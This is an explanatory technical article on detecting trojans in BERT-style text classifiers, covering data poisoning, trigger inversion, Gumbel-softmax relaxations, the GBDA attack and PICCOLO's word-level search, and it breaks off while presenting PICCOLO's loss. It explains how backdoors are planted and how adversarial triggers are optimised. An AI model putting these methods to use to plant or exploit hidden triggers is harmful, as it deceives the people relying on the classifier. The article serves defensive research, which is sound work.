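# Searching for hidden triggers in text classifiers by optimising distributions over tokens

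## What a trojan scanner for text classifiers must find

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a machine-learning model. The model works as its user expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a secret feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. A trojan scanner examines a trained model and estimates whether it contains a trojan, ideally before anyone uses the model.

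Text classifiers, which assign each text one of a fixed set of labels, are a common target for trojans. A sentiment classifier, for example, labels product and film reviews as positive or negative. *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* (2021), a collection of trained models from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three example triggers: the character "^", the word "cromulent" and the phrase "I watched an 8D movie." If the trigger is "cromulent", adding it to a negative review makes the trojaned classifier label the review positive. Positive is then the target label, which the trojaned classifier assigns to inputs containing the trigger.

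A trigger word has to change the classifier's answer without help from its meaning. Adding "not" in the right place can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, and a good classifier should then change its answer. NIST therefore tested its triggers on 100 clean models, comparing the sentiment of each text with and without the trigger, to make sure the wording alone did not unduly shift the result.

To plant a trojan, the attacker usually inserts the trigger into some of the training texts, changes their labels to the target label and trains on the mixture. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two terms:

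$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\, L(f(x;\theta),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^*}\, L(f(x\oplus t^*;\theta),\,y^*)$$

Here $f(x;\theta)$ is the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on text $x$, and $L$ is a loss, which is small when the output agrees with the given label. $D$ is the clean training data, $D^*$ is the set of texts chosen for poisoning, $\oplus$ means inserting the trigger $t^*$, and $y^*$ is the target label. The first term keeps the classifier accurate on normal text, so a suspicious buyer would learn little by testing it on more normal text. The second term installs the trojan. NIST poisoned 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the relevant class in its sentiment models, and released only models that were at least 80 per cent accurate and had triggers that worked at least 95 per cent of the time.

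### Attack success rate, and whom the trigger affects

The attack success rate (ASR) of a candidate trigger is the share of clean inputs that it flips to the target label. If a defender inserts a word into 20 negative reviews and the classifier then labels 15 of them positive, the word's ASR for the positive label is 0.75. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls the corresponding measure for text classification the label flip rate, and counts only inputs from outside the target class. Without that restriction, every review that was already positive would count as a success, even for a trigger that has no effect.

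Which inputs to count depends on the attack. A universal attack flips inputs from every other class to the target label, while a label-specific attack flips only those from one victim class. In a classifier that assigns reviews one to five stars, a universal trigger could turn every review into a five-star review, and a label-specific trigger could do so only for one-star reviews. If the defender tests the label-specific trigger on equal numbers of one-, two-, three- and four-star reviews, its ASR is about 0.25 even though the trigger works on every one-star review. To catch it, the defender has to search over the 20 possible pairs of victim and target classes, rather than the five possible targets of a universal attack. Liu, Shen and colleagues note in *PICCOLO* that label-specific attacks are generally considered harder to defend against.

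In the two-class sentiment example, the problem nearly disappears because only one class is left to be the victim. But a scanner could still miss a trigger by inserting the right word in the wrong half of a text, since some of the NIST triggers work only in the first half and others only in the second.

### What the defender has to work with

Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who has full control of training and puts a classifier online, and a user who downloads it and wants to know whether it is safe before running it. Their scanner, PICCOLO, and the one by Shen and colleagues, DBS (Dynamic Bound-Scaling), both assume full access to the model, including its weights, so the defender can compute how the loss changes with the numbers inside the model. Both also assume the defender has some clean text, up to 20 sentences per class for PICCOLO and a small subset of the clean data for DBS.

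The defender has no input containing the trigger and no poisoned training data, and knows neither the trigger nor the target label. There may be no trojan at all. The defences that Cheng and colleagues group under sample inspection can't be used here, because they look for suspicious inputs as they arrive and none has arrived yet. With twenty sentences, the defender can measure ASR only in steps of 0.05, and a defender with no other text has to search for a trigger and test it on the same sentences.

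Much of this setting comes from TrojAI, a research programme and public competition run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. NIST supplied sets of clean and trojaned models and ran the contestants' scanners on unseen models. The first four rounds used image models, and round 5, in March 2021, introduced the text sentiment classifiers described above.

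### Trigger inversion, from images to text

It made sense to start with images, where a method for finding unknown triggers already existed. This method, trigger inversion, reconstructs a trigger by optimising an inserted input until the model gives the target label. The best-known early version is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It relies on the idea that a trojan creates a shortcut to its target label. If a small sticker sends any picture to label A, then the smallest change that sends all pictures to A can be no larger than the sticker. For a label without a trojan, the smallest such change should be much larger.

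To measure that change, they replaced part of each image $x$ with a pattern $\Delta$, using a mask $m$ whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it completely). For a given label $y$ they solved

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; L\big(f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\,y\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first part pushes the images towards label $y$. The second penalises a large mask, and the weight $\lambda$ was adjusted during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the images still flipped. They repeated the search for every label and looked for one whose mask was abnormally small compared with the others.

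This worked on the six trojaned networks they tried. Each was clearly above the threshold on their outlier measure, and none of the matching clean networks crossed it, although in one trojaned face-recognition model the method also flagged 23 labels that had no trojan. The reconstructed triggers could differ from the real ones, because inversion finds an input that works, which may not be the one the attacker used. For handwritten digits, the search recovered a mask of size 12 in the right corner of the image, where the real trigger was a square of 16 pixels. In a face-recognition model with a much larger trigger, of size 3,481, it found one of size 311 in a different place.

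Planted triggers resemble adversarial patches, which are image fragments that fool a model nobody has tampered with. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest such patch. Its success therefore depends on planted triggers being smaller than the patches that fool clean models. Empirically they tend to be, but this isn't guaranteed for every model or for text.

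For text, Shen and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$L_{\text{inv}}(t,y) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\, L\big(f(x\oplus t;\theta),\,y\big)$$

where $D'$ is the defender's small clean set. The weights $\theta$ now stay fixed and the inserted sequence $t$ varies, the reverse of what the attacker did. For the sentiment classifier this means two searches, one for words that turn the negative reviews positive and one for words that do the opposite. Against a label-specific attack on a classifier with more labels, the average should run over sentences from the victim class only.

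The method assumes that, in a trojaned model, the search will reach a much lower loss for the true target label than for any other label. It also assumes that the lowest loss found in a trojaned model will be far below the lowest found in a clean one. Both assumptions are plausible, as they are for images, because the attacker used part of the training to make one particular sequence produce one particular label.

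The formula no longer includes a penalty on size, and there is no easy replacement for text. A mask over pixels can shrink gradually, but a phrase can only shrink by whole words. Starting with a long insertion and trimming it does not work well either. As Liu and colleagues point out, an optimiser can easily find a long sequence of words that flips the classification of every review, even in a clean sentiment model, because enough praise will outweigh almost any complaint. The search therefore has to favour short insertions, even though the length of the real trigger is unknown.

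Trying every possible trigger is feasible if the trigger is a single token (a word or a piece of a word). BERT, a widely used language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so testing each of them on 20 sentences takes about 610,000 runs of the model. But there are roughly 28 trillion sequences of three tokens, before counting the places where each could go. Gradient descent avoids trying them all by repeatedly computing which small change to the input would lower the loss and making that change, so it needs an input that can change by small amounts.

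### Where the gradient stops

Text does not provide one, because of the classifier's first steps. Liu and colleagues follow the sentence "she has poor judgements" through a BERT-based sentiment model. A tokeniser splits the sentence into tokens and gives each one an integer, its token id. "Judgements" becomes two tokens, "judgement" (id 21261) and "s" (id 1116). BERT also puts a special classifier token at the front, so the four words become a list of six integers.

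Next, each id selects a row from a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that represents the token inside the model. A transformer, the main body of the network, takes the six embeddings and produces six new vectors that also reflect the surrounding words. The vector at the classifier token's position summarises the sentence. A small classifier takes this vector as input and returns "negative".

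Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss through the classifier and the transformer as far as the embeddings, but not to the token ids. The embedding of the token with id $k$ is $e = M[k]$, the $k$-th row of the embedding table $M$. The gradient with respect to $e$ has 768 components, each describing how a slight change in one number in the embedding affects the loss. There is no gradient with respect to $k$, because $k$ is an integer and cannot change slightly. Moving from id 21261 to 21262 selects a different token, and the order of the rows carries no information about how the loss will change.

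Reese and colleagues observe that image models are differentiable all the way back to the input image, and that this greatly helped trigger inversion. In a text model, the gradient shows how the embedding should change, but not which token, if any, would produce that change.

### Why a free embedding is not enough

One way to avoid the non-differentiable step from words to embeddings is to start the search after it. The defender inserts a vector $v$ of 768 numbers among the embeddings of each sentence, adjusts it by gradient descent until the classifier changes its labels for the sentences, and then looks for the word whose embedding is nearest to $v$. Every step of the optimisation is differentiable, but the final conversion from $v$ to a word causes problems.

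Liu and colleagues show this on model #231 from TrojAI's round 6, which has the trigger "immensity". The optimised vector flipped all 20 sentences, an ASR of 1.0, which matches the real trigger's ASR. The nearest trigger word to the vector was "lankan", which had an ASR of only 0.25. A defender who judged the model by "lankan" would probably have let it through.

Each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens is a point in a 768-dimensional space. If each coordinate is a 32-bit number, the space contains $(2^{32})^{768}$ possible vectors, almost none of which belong to a token. Shen and colleagues add that a language model trains only on the vectors of valid tokens, so its behaviour elsewhere is largely undefined. Gradient descent can end at any vector in these regions where the loss is low. The nearest token may be some distance from that vector, and even a small difference between the two can change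 the model's answer.

Treating the successful vector itself as evidence of a trojan, without translating it into words, would be risky. A clean model has large regions of input space that its training never covered, and a vector from one of them might flip all 20 sentences too. An attacker who can only type text into the classifier also couldn't use such a vector. The search has to stay close enough to real tokens that its result still works as text, which is why PICCOLO and DBS optimise a probability distribution over the vocabulary instead of a free vector.

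## Replacing tokens with probability distributions

A matrix multiplication can replace the table lookup that stops the gradient. The first step is to write each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. If $t$ is the one-hot vector of the token with id $k$, multiplying it by the embedding table $M$ keeps row $k$ and cancels every other row:

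$$tM = \sum_j t_j\, M[j] = M[k]$$

This is the embedding that the lookup would have returned, so the model's answers stay the same. But the entries of $t$, unlike a token id, can change slightly. Moving 0.01 of the weight from token $k$ to token $j$ moves the embedding a hundredth of the way from $M[k]$ to $M[j]$, and backpropagation can compute what that does to the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_j} = M[j]\cdot\nabla_e L$$

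Here $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient at the current embedding. A single backward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and shifting a small amount of weight towards the tokens with the lowest scores lowers the loss fastest.

To use these gradients, the search has to allow vectors that are not one-hot, so $t$ can be any point in the probability simplex, the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The one-hot vectors are the corners of the simplex, and every other point divides the weight among several tokens. Each point in the simplex is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and multiplying it by $M$ gives the average embedding under that distribution. Replacing a discrete choice with a continuous quantity is called a relaxation. In a scan, the words of the clean sentences stay one-hot and only the inserted vectors vary.

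An ordinary gradient step could make some entries negative or change their sum. Shen and colleagues avoid this by optimising a score $w_j$ for each token, which can be any real number, and turning the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j)}{\sum_v \exp(w_v)}$$

The weights are always positive and sum to 1. Because none of them can be zero, they can never be exactly one-hot, so the search can approach a single token but not reach it.

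### The convex hull of the embeddings

The embeddings available to this search form a region that Shen and colleagues define as

$$\mathcal{V} = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{p} \alpha_j\, e(c_j) \;\Big|\; \sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_j = 1,\; \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_p$ are the tokens in the vocabulary and $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$. This is the convex hull of the embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. For three tokens in a plane it is the triangle with the tokens at its corners. A trigger of several tokens has one point in the hull for each position, and these points can move independently.

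The hull excludes vectors far from the whole vocabulary. For any point in the hull, each coordinate falls between the lowest and highest values of that coordinate among real tokens, and the point is no further from the origin than the furthest token. Free embeddings have no such limits. Liu and colleagues warn that weights that don't sum to 1 can also produce exceptionally large embeddings.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) used a convex hull for a related problem, training classifiers to withstand the replacement of words by synonyms. The hull is the smallest convex region containing all the permitted words. Earlier work had used either a ball around the original word, which could leave out some synonyms, or a box around all the synonyms, which included a lot of unnecessary space. That space can grow exponentially with the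 number of dimensions.

But almost every point in the hull is still a mixture of tokens, and the model has never trained on such mixtures.

### False triggers inside the hull

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with embeddings (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The classifier changes its label when both coordinates of the inserted embedding are greater than 1. None of the tokens does this, because each has at least one coordinate equal to 0. But the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) give

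$$0.4\,(0,0) + 0.3\,(4,0) + 0.3\,(0,4) = (1.2,\,1.2)$$

which flips the label. This point is a false trigger: it works as an embedding, yet no token produces it. Nor is it a rare accident, since a quarter of the triangle's area flips the label although none of its corners does.

Turning the mixture back into a single token does not give a working trigger. A has the largest weight and is also the nearest token, but its ASR is zero. Sampling a token according to the weights gives A, B or C, and none of them works. This happens because the model is not linear. Its output for an average embedding can differ from the average of its outputs for the separate tokens.

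Now suppose an attacker has planted a trojan whose trigger is a fourth token, D, at (3, 3). D flips the label by itself, but so does the earlier mixture of A, B and C. If the search reaches the mixture first, there is little loss left to reduce, so it may never reach D. The search can therefore end with a low loss in both the clean and the trojaned model without finding the trigger.

Different weights can also produce the same embedding. The point (1.2, 1.2) is also 0.6 of A plus 0.4 of D, so the classifier gives the same answer for both mixtures, even though the real trigger has a weight of 0.4 in one and zero in the other. This ambiguity is much greater in BERT, which turns 30,522 weights into only 768 coordinates. For any distribution that the softmax produces, the weights can change in at least 29,753 independent directions without changing the embedding or the loss. A token's weight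 is therefore only a rough guide to whether it belongs to the trigger.

Shen and colleagues saw these problems in real models. When they optimised directly over the hull, they got "excessive false results", such as vectors with a little weight on every token. These could have a very small loss without corresponding to any valid token, and points in a large area around the real trigger had about as small a loss as the trigger itself. A scanner therefore needs a way to push the search towards the corners.

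### Gumbel noise and temperature

One way is to add noise, so that the model receives something close to a single token at each step. The method comes from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016), which aimed to train networks that make discrete choices internally. It builds on a known trick for drawing a token at random, which adds an independent random number $g_j$ to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its own probability. The formula $g = -\log(-\log u)$ gives a Gumbel number when $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

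Picking the highest total is again a discrete choice with no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a softmax over the noisy scores:

$$\tilde\pi_j = \frac{\exp\big((w_j + g_j)/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((w_v + g_v)/T\big)}$$

The result $\tilde\pi$ is a differentiable approximation of a sampled token. At a low temperature $T$, small differences between the scores become large differences between the weights, and $\tilde\pi$ is almost one-hot. At a high temperature, the weights become nearly equal.

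In the three-token example, take the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) again and suppose that the noise happens to be 0.1 for A, 1.0 for B and −0.3 for C. B now has the highest total, and the temperature determines how much of the weight it gets:

| Temperature | Weights of A, B and C | Embedding | Does the label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33, 0.35, 0.31 | (1.42, 1.25) | Yes |
| 1 | 0.30, 0.55, 0.15 | (2.20, 0.60) | No |
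| 0.1 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | (3.99, 0.00) | No |

Without noise, the search would evaluate the point (1.2, 1.2) every time and count it as a success. With noise and a low temperature, most samples land close to A, B or C, where the label does not flip, so the average loss is high and gradient descent moves the weights elsewhere. At a temperature of 10, the samples stay near the middle of the triangle, where the false triggers are, so the noise does little to rule them out.

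Jang and colleagues found that samples at low temperatures are close to one-hot but give gradients that vary widely from one sample to the next. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier but the samples less like real tokens. In practice, the team started at a high temperature and ended at a low one above zero. Scanners later extended this procedure much further.

They also describe a "straight-through" version, which feeds the model the highest-scoring token and uses the softmax only to compute the gradient. The loss is then always that of a real token, but the gradient does not quite match that loss.

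### GBDA, an attack on single sentences

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) applied the Gumbel-softmax to text in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their method, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), changes a few tokens in one sentence so that an ordinary classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still understand it the same way. They did not use it to look for trojans.

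GBDA keeps a matrix $\Theta$ of scores, with a row for each position in the sentence and a column for each token in the vocabulary. At the start, all the scores in a row are zero except that of the original token, which is 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary, that gives the original token a probability of about 84 or 99 per cent, so the search begins close to the original sentence.

The main part of the objective is a margin loss:

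$$\ell(x, y) = \max\Big(\phi(x)_y - \max_{k\neq y}\phi(x)_k + \kappa,\; 0\Big)$$

Here $\phi(x)_k$ is the classifier's score for label $k$, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss falls to zero once the score for any wrong label exceeds the score for the correct one by at least $\kappa$. A trojan scanner, by contrast, targets one label at a time.

A search with this loss alone would be free to turn the sentence into nonsense. Guo and colleagues therefore added two terms, giving the full objective

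$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\,\ell\big(e(\tilde\pi), y\big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi)$$

where the average is over Gumbel-softmax samples $\tilde\pi$ and $e(\tilde\pi)$ is the sequence of mixed embeddings. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, measures how improbable a language model finds the text, so a lower value should mean more fluent writing. The last term, $\rho$, measures the change in meaning. It uses BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text, judging similarity by vectors that take the context into account. Both terms accept probability vectors in place of tokens, so gradients pass through them too.

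In a news story about Turkey and the European Commission, the attack without the fluency term produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the term, it produced "eurozone Union", which is odd but made of real words. Both versions changed the classifier's label from world news to business.

Each search ran for 100 steps with ten samples per step. Guo and colleagues then drew a whole token for each position from the final probabilities and gave the resulting text to the classifier. The soft objective only approximates the loss on real text, so the classifier still labelled some of these texts correctly after a successful search. They therefore drew up to 100 texts and stopped at the first one the classifier got wrong. This reduced a BERT model's accuracy on film reviews from 93.0 to 3.0 per cent, and on news topics from 95.1 to 2.5 per cent.

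Even a sequence of whole tokens can change when it is written out as text and tokenised again. In one case the attack chose "jui" followed by "cy", which form "juicy". The tokeniser splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the classifier receives different tokens from those the search selected. About 2 per cent of tokens changed in this way. The changes had little effect on the attack, and the reported accuracies already include them. A scanner also needs to check its candidate triggers after converting them to text and tokenising them again, since someone using a trigger has to type it.

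GBDA can only replace tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not extend easily to adding or deleting them, and *SPARTA* (2025), a study of image-segmentation models that used GBDA as a baseline, repeats the point. This matters less for a scanner, because the defender can insert a fixed number of blank positions in a fixed place and use the search only to choose the tokens that fill them.

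### Turning the attack into a scanner

Liu and colleagues adapted GBDA in this way as a comparison for PICCOLO. An attack on one sentence may exploit something peculiar to that sentence, but a trojan's trigger has to work on many. They therefore searched for one sequence that would flip the whole set of clean sentences to a chosen label. In the notation used for trigger inversion, the search is

$$\min_\Theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\; L\big(f(x\oplus\tilde\pi),\,y\big)$$

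The search inserts the same vectors into every sentence $x$ in the clean set $D'$ and combines the gradients from all the sentences to update one shared set of scores. A three-token trigger in BERT requires 91,566 scores, regardless of sentence length. The original GBDA requires more than 600,000 for a single 20-token sentence.

The fluency and similarity terms would probably not help here, because a trigger does not have to preserve a review's meaning or fit its grammar. The phrase triggers in TrojAI's round 6 were strings of random words, such as "needfully innumerably mostly irregardless fast", and a penalty on improbable text would steer the search away from them.

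In the final step, Liu and colleagues took the tokens with the largest weights at each position, rather than drawing random texts, and tested them alone and in combination on the clean sentences. Taking the top ten tokens at each of three positions leaves 1,000 three-token sequences to try instead of 28 trillion.

Testing real tokens protects the defender from treating a mixture as a trojan. In the example with A, B and C, all three tokens would fail and the scanner would correctly find nothing. But the test cannot recover a trigger that the search ranked low. If D is present and the search stops at the weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0), testing the top three tokens misses it, so the false trigger leads to a missed trojan instead of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues report that the adapted GBDA worked well on characters and simple words, but not on phrases or on words that the tokeniser splits into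 several pieces.

Wang (2024), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, a student project at Hofstra University, planned a similar detector. The project had 95 trojaned and 94 clean BERT sentiment models. Its simplest practical detector inserted candidate triggers from a list one at a time, and reached an accuracy of 0.91 but missed some phrase triggers. The planned alternative would use the Gumbel-softmax to search for triggers of 1, 3 and 8 tokens for each class. It would repeat each search three times to find a variety of triggers, for a total of 18 searches per model. The detector would then use the loss from each search as evidence, and check whether the model's attention concentrated on the triggers found. Wang describes this part as only partly done and gives no results.

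### A shorter list, or a direct jump to a token

Dong and colleagues dealt with unrealistic mixtures by making the hull much smaller and penalising mixtures within it. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), gives each word in a sentence its own list of permitted substitutes, usually words with a similar meaning. It searches the hull of that list for the mixture that most damages the classifier's answer. The penalty is the entropy of the weights:

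$$\mathcal{H}(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all the tokens have equal weight. In the example with four tokens, the mixture of A, B and C has an entropy of 1.09, and the mixture of A and D has an entropy of 0.67. Both give the same embedding, so the classifier's output is the same, and an entropy penalty would favour the second mixture, which includes the real trigger. But the penalty favours A alone and D alone equally, and A alone does not work as a trigger. The penalty has to be strong enough to discourage mixtures, but not so strong that the search settles on any token that happens to be close.

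ASCC uses these mixtures to train more robust classifiers. One classifier's accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 61.6 per cent without the penalty to 75.7 per cent with a penalty weight of 10. This suggests that sparser mixtures are closer to the substitutions a real attacker would make, although the experiment measured the trained classifier's accuracy, not how often the search ended at a real word.

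A trojan scanner cannot use ASCC's short lists of synonyms. Shen and colleagues point out that ASCC has about ten candidates for each word, while a trigger can be any of more than 30,000 tokens. A list of synonyms for the words in a film review would be unlikely to include a trigger such as "cromulent".

It is also possible to avoid mixtures altogether. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, start with a real sequence, such as "the the the", and add it to every sentence in a batch. They compute the average gradient of the loss at each trigger token's embedding and replace the token with the one that minimises

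$$\big(e' - e\big)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

where $e$ is the current embedding and $e'$ is that of a candidate. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the candidate took the current token's place. It ranks the tokens by the same dot products that gave the gradient for a one-hot vector. The difference is that a relaxed search moves a little weight towards the promising tokens, while this method jumps all the way to one of them. The current trigger is therefore always made of real tokens, and no false trigger can arise between them.

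The estimate can be wrong over such a long jump. Suppose the loss in the four-token example is $-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates, and the search is at B, (4, 0). The gradient there is (0, −4), so the estimated change in the loss is −16 for C and −12 for D. The method therefore picks C, although moving there leaves the loss at zero and moving to D lowers it to −9. Wallace and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping several of the best candidates for each position and comparing their actual losses, a procedure called beam search. In the example, keeping two candidates is enough to find D.

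Their results also show that restricting the search to real tokens is not enough for a scanner to tell a trojaned model from a clean one. They attacked models with no planted trojan, and excluded words with obvious sentiment so that the search could not just add "amazing" to a bad review. The search still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. A defender who found that phrase while scanning an unknown model could wrongly conclude that the model had a trojan, because the phrase consists of real words and flips most positive reviews.

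## Searching over whole words instead of subword tokens

A search over token distributions also fails on model #231 from TrojAI's round 6, where the free-embedding search ended at "lankan". The model's trigger, "immensity", is a single word, but the tokeniser splits it into "im", "men" and "sity". Liu and colleagues had their adapted GBDA optimise three consecutive token vectors, exactly as many as the trigger needs. The search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which have an ASR of 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the real trigger. No combination of the top ten tokens from each vector did better, so at least one of the correct tokens must have been missing from its vector's top ten.

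The search did not even find the order of the tokens. The weights were similar at all three positions, with "im", "van" and "duty" the largest at each. This can happen because each position has its own scores, which affect those at other positions only through the loss. The trojan responds to "men" between "im" and "sity", but early in the search the first and third positions still hold mixtures of many tokens. The gradient therefore favours "men" only weakly until its neighbours are in place, and the same is true of "im" and "sity". Tokens that lower the loss slightly by themselves gain weight first, and the search can get stuck on them.

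PICCOLO avoids this by searching over whole words. A single number then controls all three pieces of "immensity", so they rise and fall together.

### From words to tokens

PICCOLO represents an unknown word by a vector $x$ of 7,000 probabilities, one for each common word it could be. The classifier takes tokens as input, so Liu and colleagues convert words into tokens with a fixed matrix that they build before the search starts.

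To build it, they look up the token ids of each word in the list. The longest word has seven tokens, so every word gets seven slots. A word's own tokens go in its last slots, and the earlier slots hold the padding token, a filler normally used to make texts equally long. "Way" is a single token, so it has six slots of padding in front of it, while "immensity" has three tokens and four slots of padding. Each slot is a one-hot vector over BERT's 30,522 tokens.

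Multiplying $x$ by this matrix gives a distribution over tokens for each slot. If $x$ puts a weight of 0.4 on "way" and 0.6 on "immensity", the slots contain:

| Slot | "way" | "immensity" | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | padding | padding | padding |
| 5 | padding | im | 0.4 padding + 0.6 im |
| 6 | padding | men | 0.4 padding + 0.6 men |
| 7 | way | sity | 0.4 way + 0.6 sity |

A second multiplication, by the embedding table $M$, turns the distributions into embeddings. If $W_k$ is the part of the word-to-token matrix that describes slot $k$, the embedding in that slot is

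$$e_k = x\,W_k\,M$$

Both multiplications are differentiable. If $t_{i,k}$ is the id of the token in slot $k$ of word $i$, the gradient for that word's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k=1}^{7} M[t_{i,k}]\cdot\nabla_{e_k}L$$

This sums seven gradients of the kind a token search computes separately. "Im" can gain weight only as part of a word, and the rest of that word gains the same weight in the following slots.

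Suppose, as a simplification, that the trojan's effect is proportional to the product of the weights on "im", "men" and "sity", and that each weight is 0.1. Doubling the weight on "im" alone raises the product from 0.001 to 0.002, but doubling the weight on "immensity" doubles all three weights and raises the product to 0.008. A step towards the right word therefore increases the effect much more than a step towards one of its pieces. In model #231, the weights on the three pieces rose together in their proper slots, and the search found the trigger.

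The search is also smaller. PICCOLO looks for two unknown words at a time, which takes 14,000 scores, compared with 91,566 for three tokens. The words on the list form only 49 million ordered pairs, but the search cannot return a trigger word that isn't on the list.

Mixtures of words can still produce false triggers. An equal mixture of two three-token words gives the model the averages of their first, second and third tokens. Swapping the middle tokens would produce two nonsense words with the same averages, so the model's output cannot show which tokens belong together. But the scanner reads its answer from the word weights, which cover only real words. Typing the chosen word also produces the same tokens that the search used, apart from the padding, so the scanner avoids the problem that GBDA had with "jui" and "cy".

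### Padding and memory

For a known word, $x$ is one-hot, and the two multiplications return the same embeddings as the original lookups, with padding in front. The transformed classifier is therefore equivalent to the original only if the padding does not affect the output. Liu and colleagues assume that it does not, and none of their ablations (tests that remove one part of the method at a time) isolates the effect of padding.

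The assumption is not obviously true. Programs that run BERT normally supply a mask that excludes padding from the calculation, but a slot that is 0.4 padding and 0.6 "im" belongs only partly in the calculation. Padding also shifts the position of every word after it, and BERT adds information about each token's position to its embedding.

Padding only the inserted words would limit any harm, since the known words can use the ordinary lookup. It would also save space, because padding every word to seven slots makes a 70-word review 490 tokens long, close to BERT's maximum of 512. Testing the final candidates in the original model, without padding, would catch a word that worked only because of the padding, but it would not recover a trigger that the search had missed because of the padding.

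The word-to-token matrix can also take up a lot of memory. Written out in full, it has 7,000 × 7 × 30,522 entries, or about 1.5 billion, nearly all of them zero. At four bytes per entry, that is about 6 GB. A list of 21,000 words would need about 18 GB, and Liu and colleagues had to stop at that size because their GPU ran out of memory.

Storing all the zeros would explain that limit. The published algorithm creates a full one-hot vector for every slot, although the code the team submitted to TrojAI, released as PurduePAML's *PICCOLO_backdoor_detection*, might store the matrix more compactly. The method needs far less memory because both matrices are constant during the search. A scanner can multiply them once and keep only the product, which gives the same embeddings and gradients. For 7,000 words, the product has 7,000 × 7 × 768 entries and takes about 150 MB, rising to about 450 MB for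 21,000 words.

### Weights that do not always sum to one

The word vector needs entries between 0 and 1. PICCOLO does not use a softmax for this. It gives each word a score $z_j$, which can be any real number, and sets

$$x_j = \frac{\tanh(z_j) + 1}{2}$$

A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.98 and a score of −2 gives 0.02. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a weight changes slowly when it is near 0 or 1. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, 2022) uses the flat ends similarly for images, with one end representing the largest possible change and the other no change.

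With a softmax, one word can gain weight only if others lose it, whereas with tanh each weight depends only on its own score, so several words can approach 1 at the same time. The scanner therefore has to normalise the weights to sum to 1 to turn them back into a distribution. Liu and colleagues do this only every 30 epochs (rounds of optimisation), or about three times in a 100-epoch search.

Between normalisations, the word vector leaves the probability simplex, and the embeddings can leave the convex hull. In the earlier example, tokens B and C are at (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the trigger D is at (3, 3). Weights of 0.9 on both B and C give the embedding (3.6, 3.6), which no weighted average of the tokens can produce. If the loss is $-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two coordinates, the loss there is about −13, compared with −9 at the trigger. Normalisation moves the embedding to (2, 2), where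 the loss is −4, but until then the search can favour B and C over D.

Liu and colleagues accept this risk for 30 epochs at a time because they found that normalising in every epoch kept the weights of real trigger words low. Their example is model #47, whose trigger is "supposing knowingly screaming immune fixer stances". The word "immune" clearly stood out from the other words they plotted only when they delayed normalisation.

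The justification for delayed normalisation is empirical, but there is a plausible explanation for why it works. Several words in a six-word trigger may each lower the loss, and on the simplex they have to share a total weight of 1 with each other and with thousands of irrelevant words. Delaying normalisation gives the weight of each trigger word time to grow before the weights must sum to 1 again. PICCOLO can delay normalisation because it needs only a ranking of likely trigger words, which it then tests, rather than a distribution that settles on one word.

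### The loss function

For each possible target label $\ell$, PICCOLO minimises a loss with four terms:

$$\min_z\; L(y_z,\ell) \;-\; 0.2\,(r\cdot I_\ell) \;+\; w_3\sum_j x_j \;+\; 0.5\,L(y'_z,\ell_0)$$

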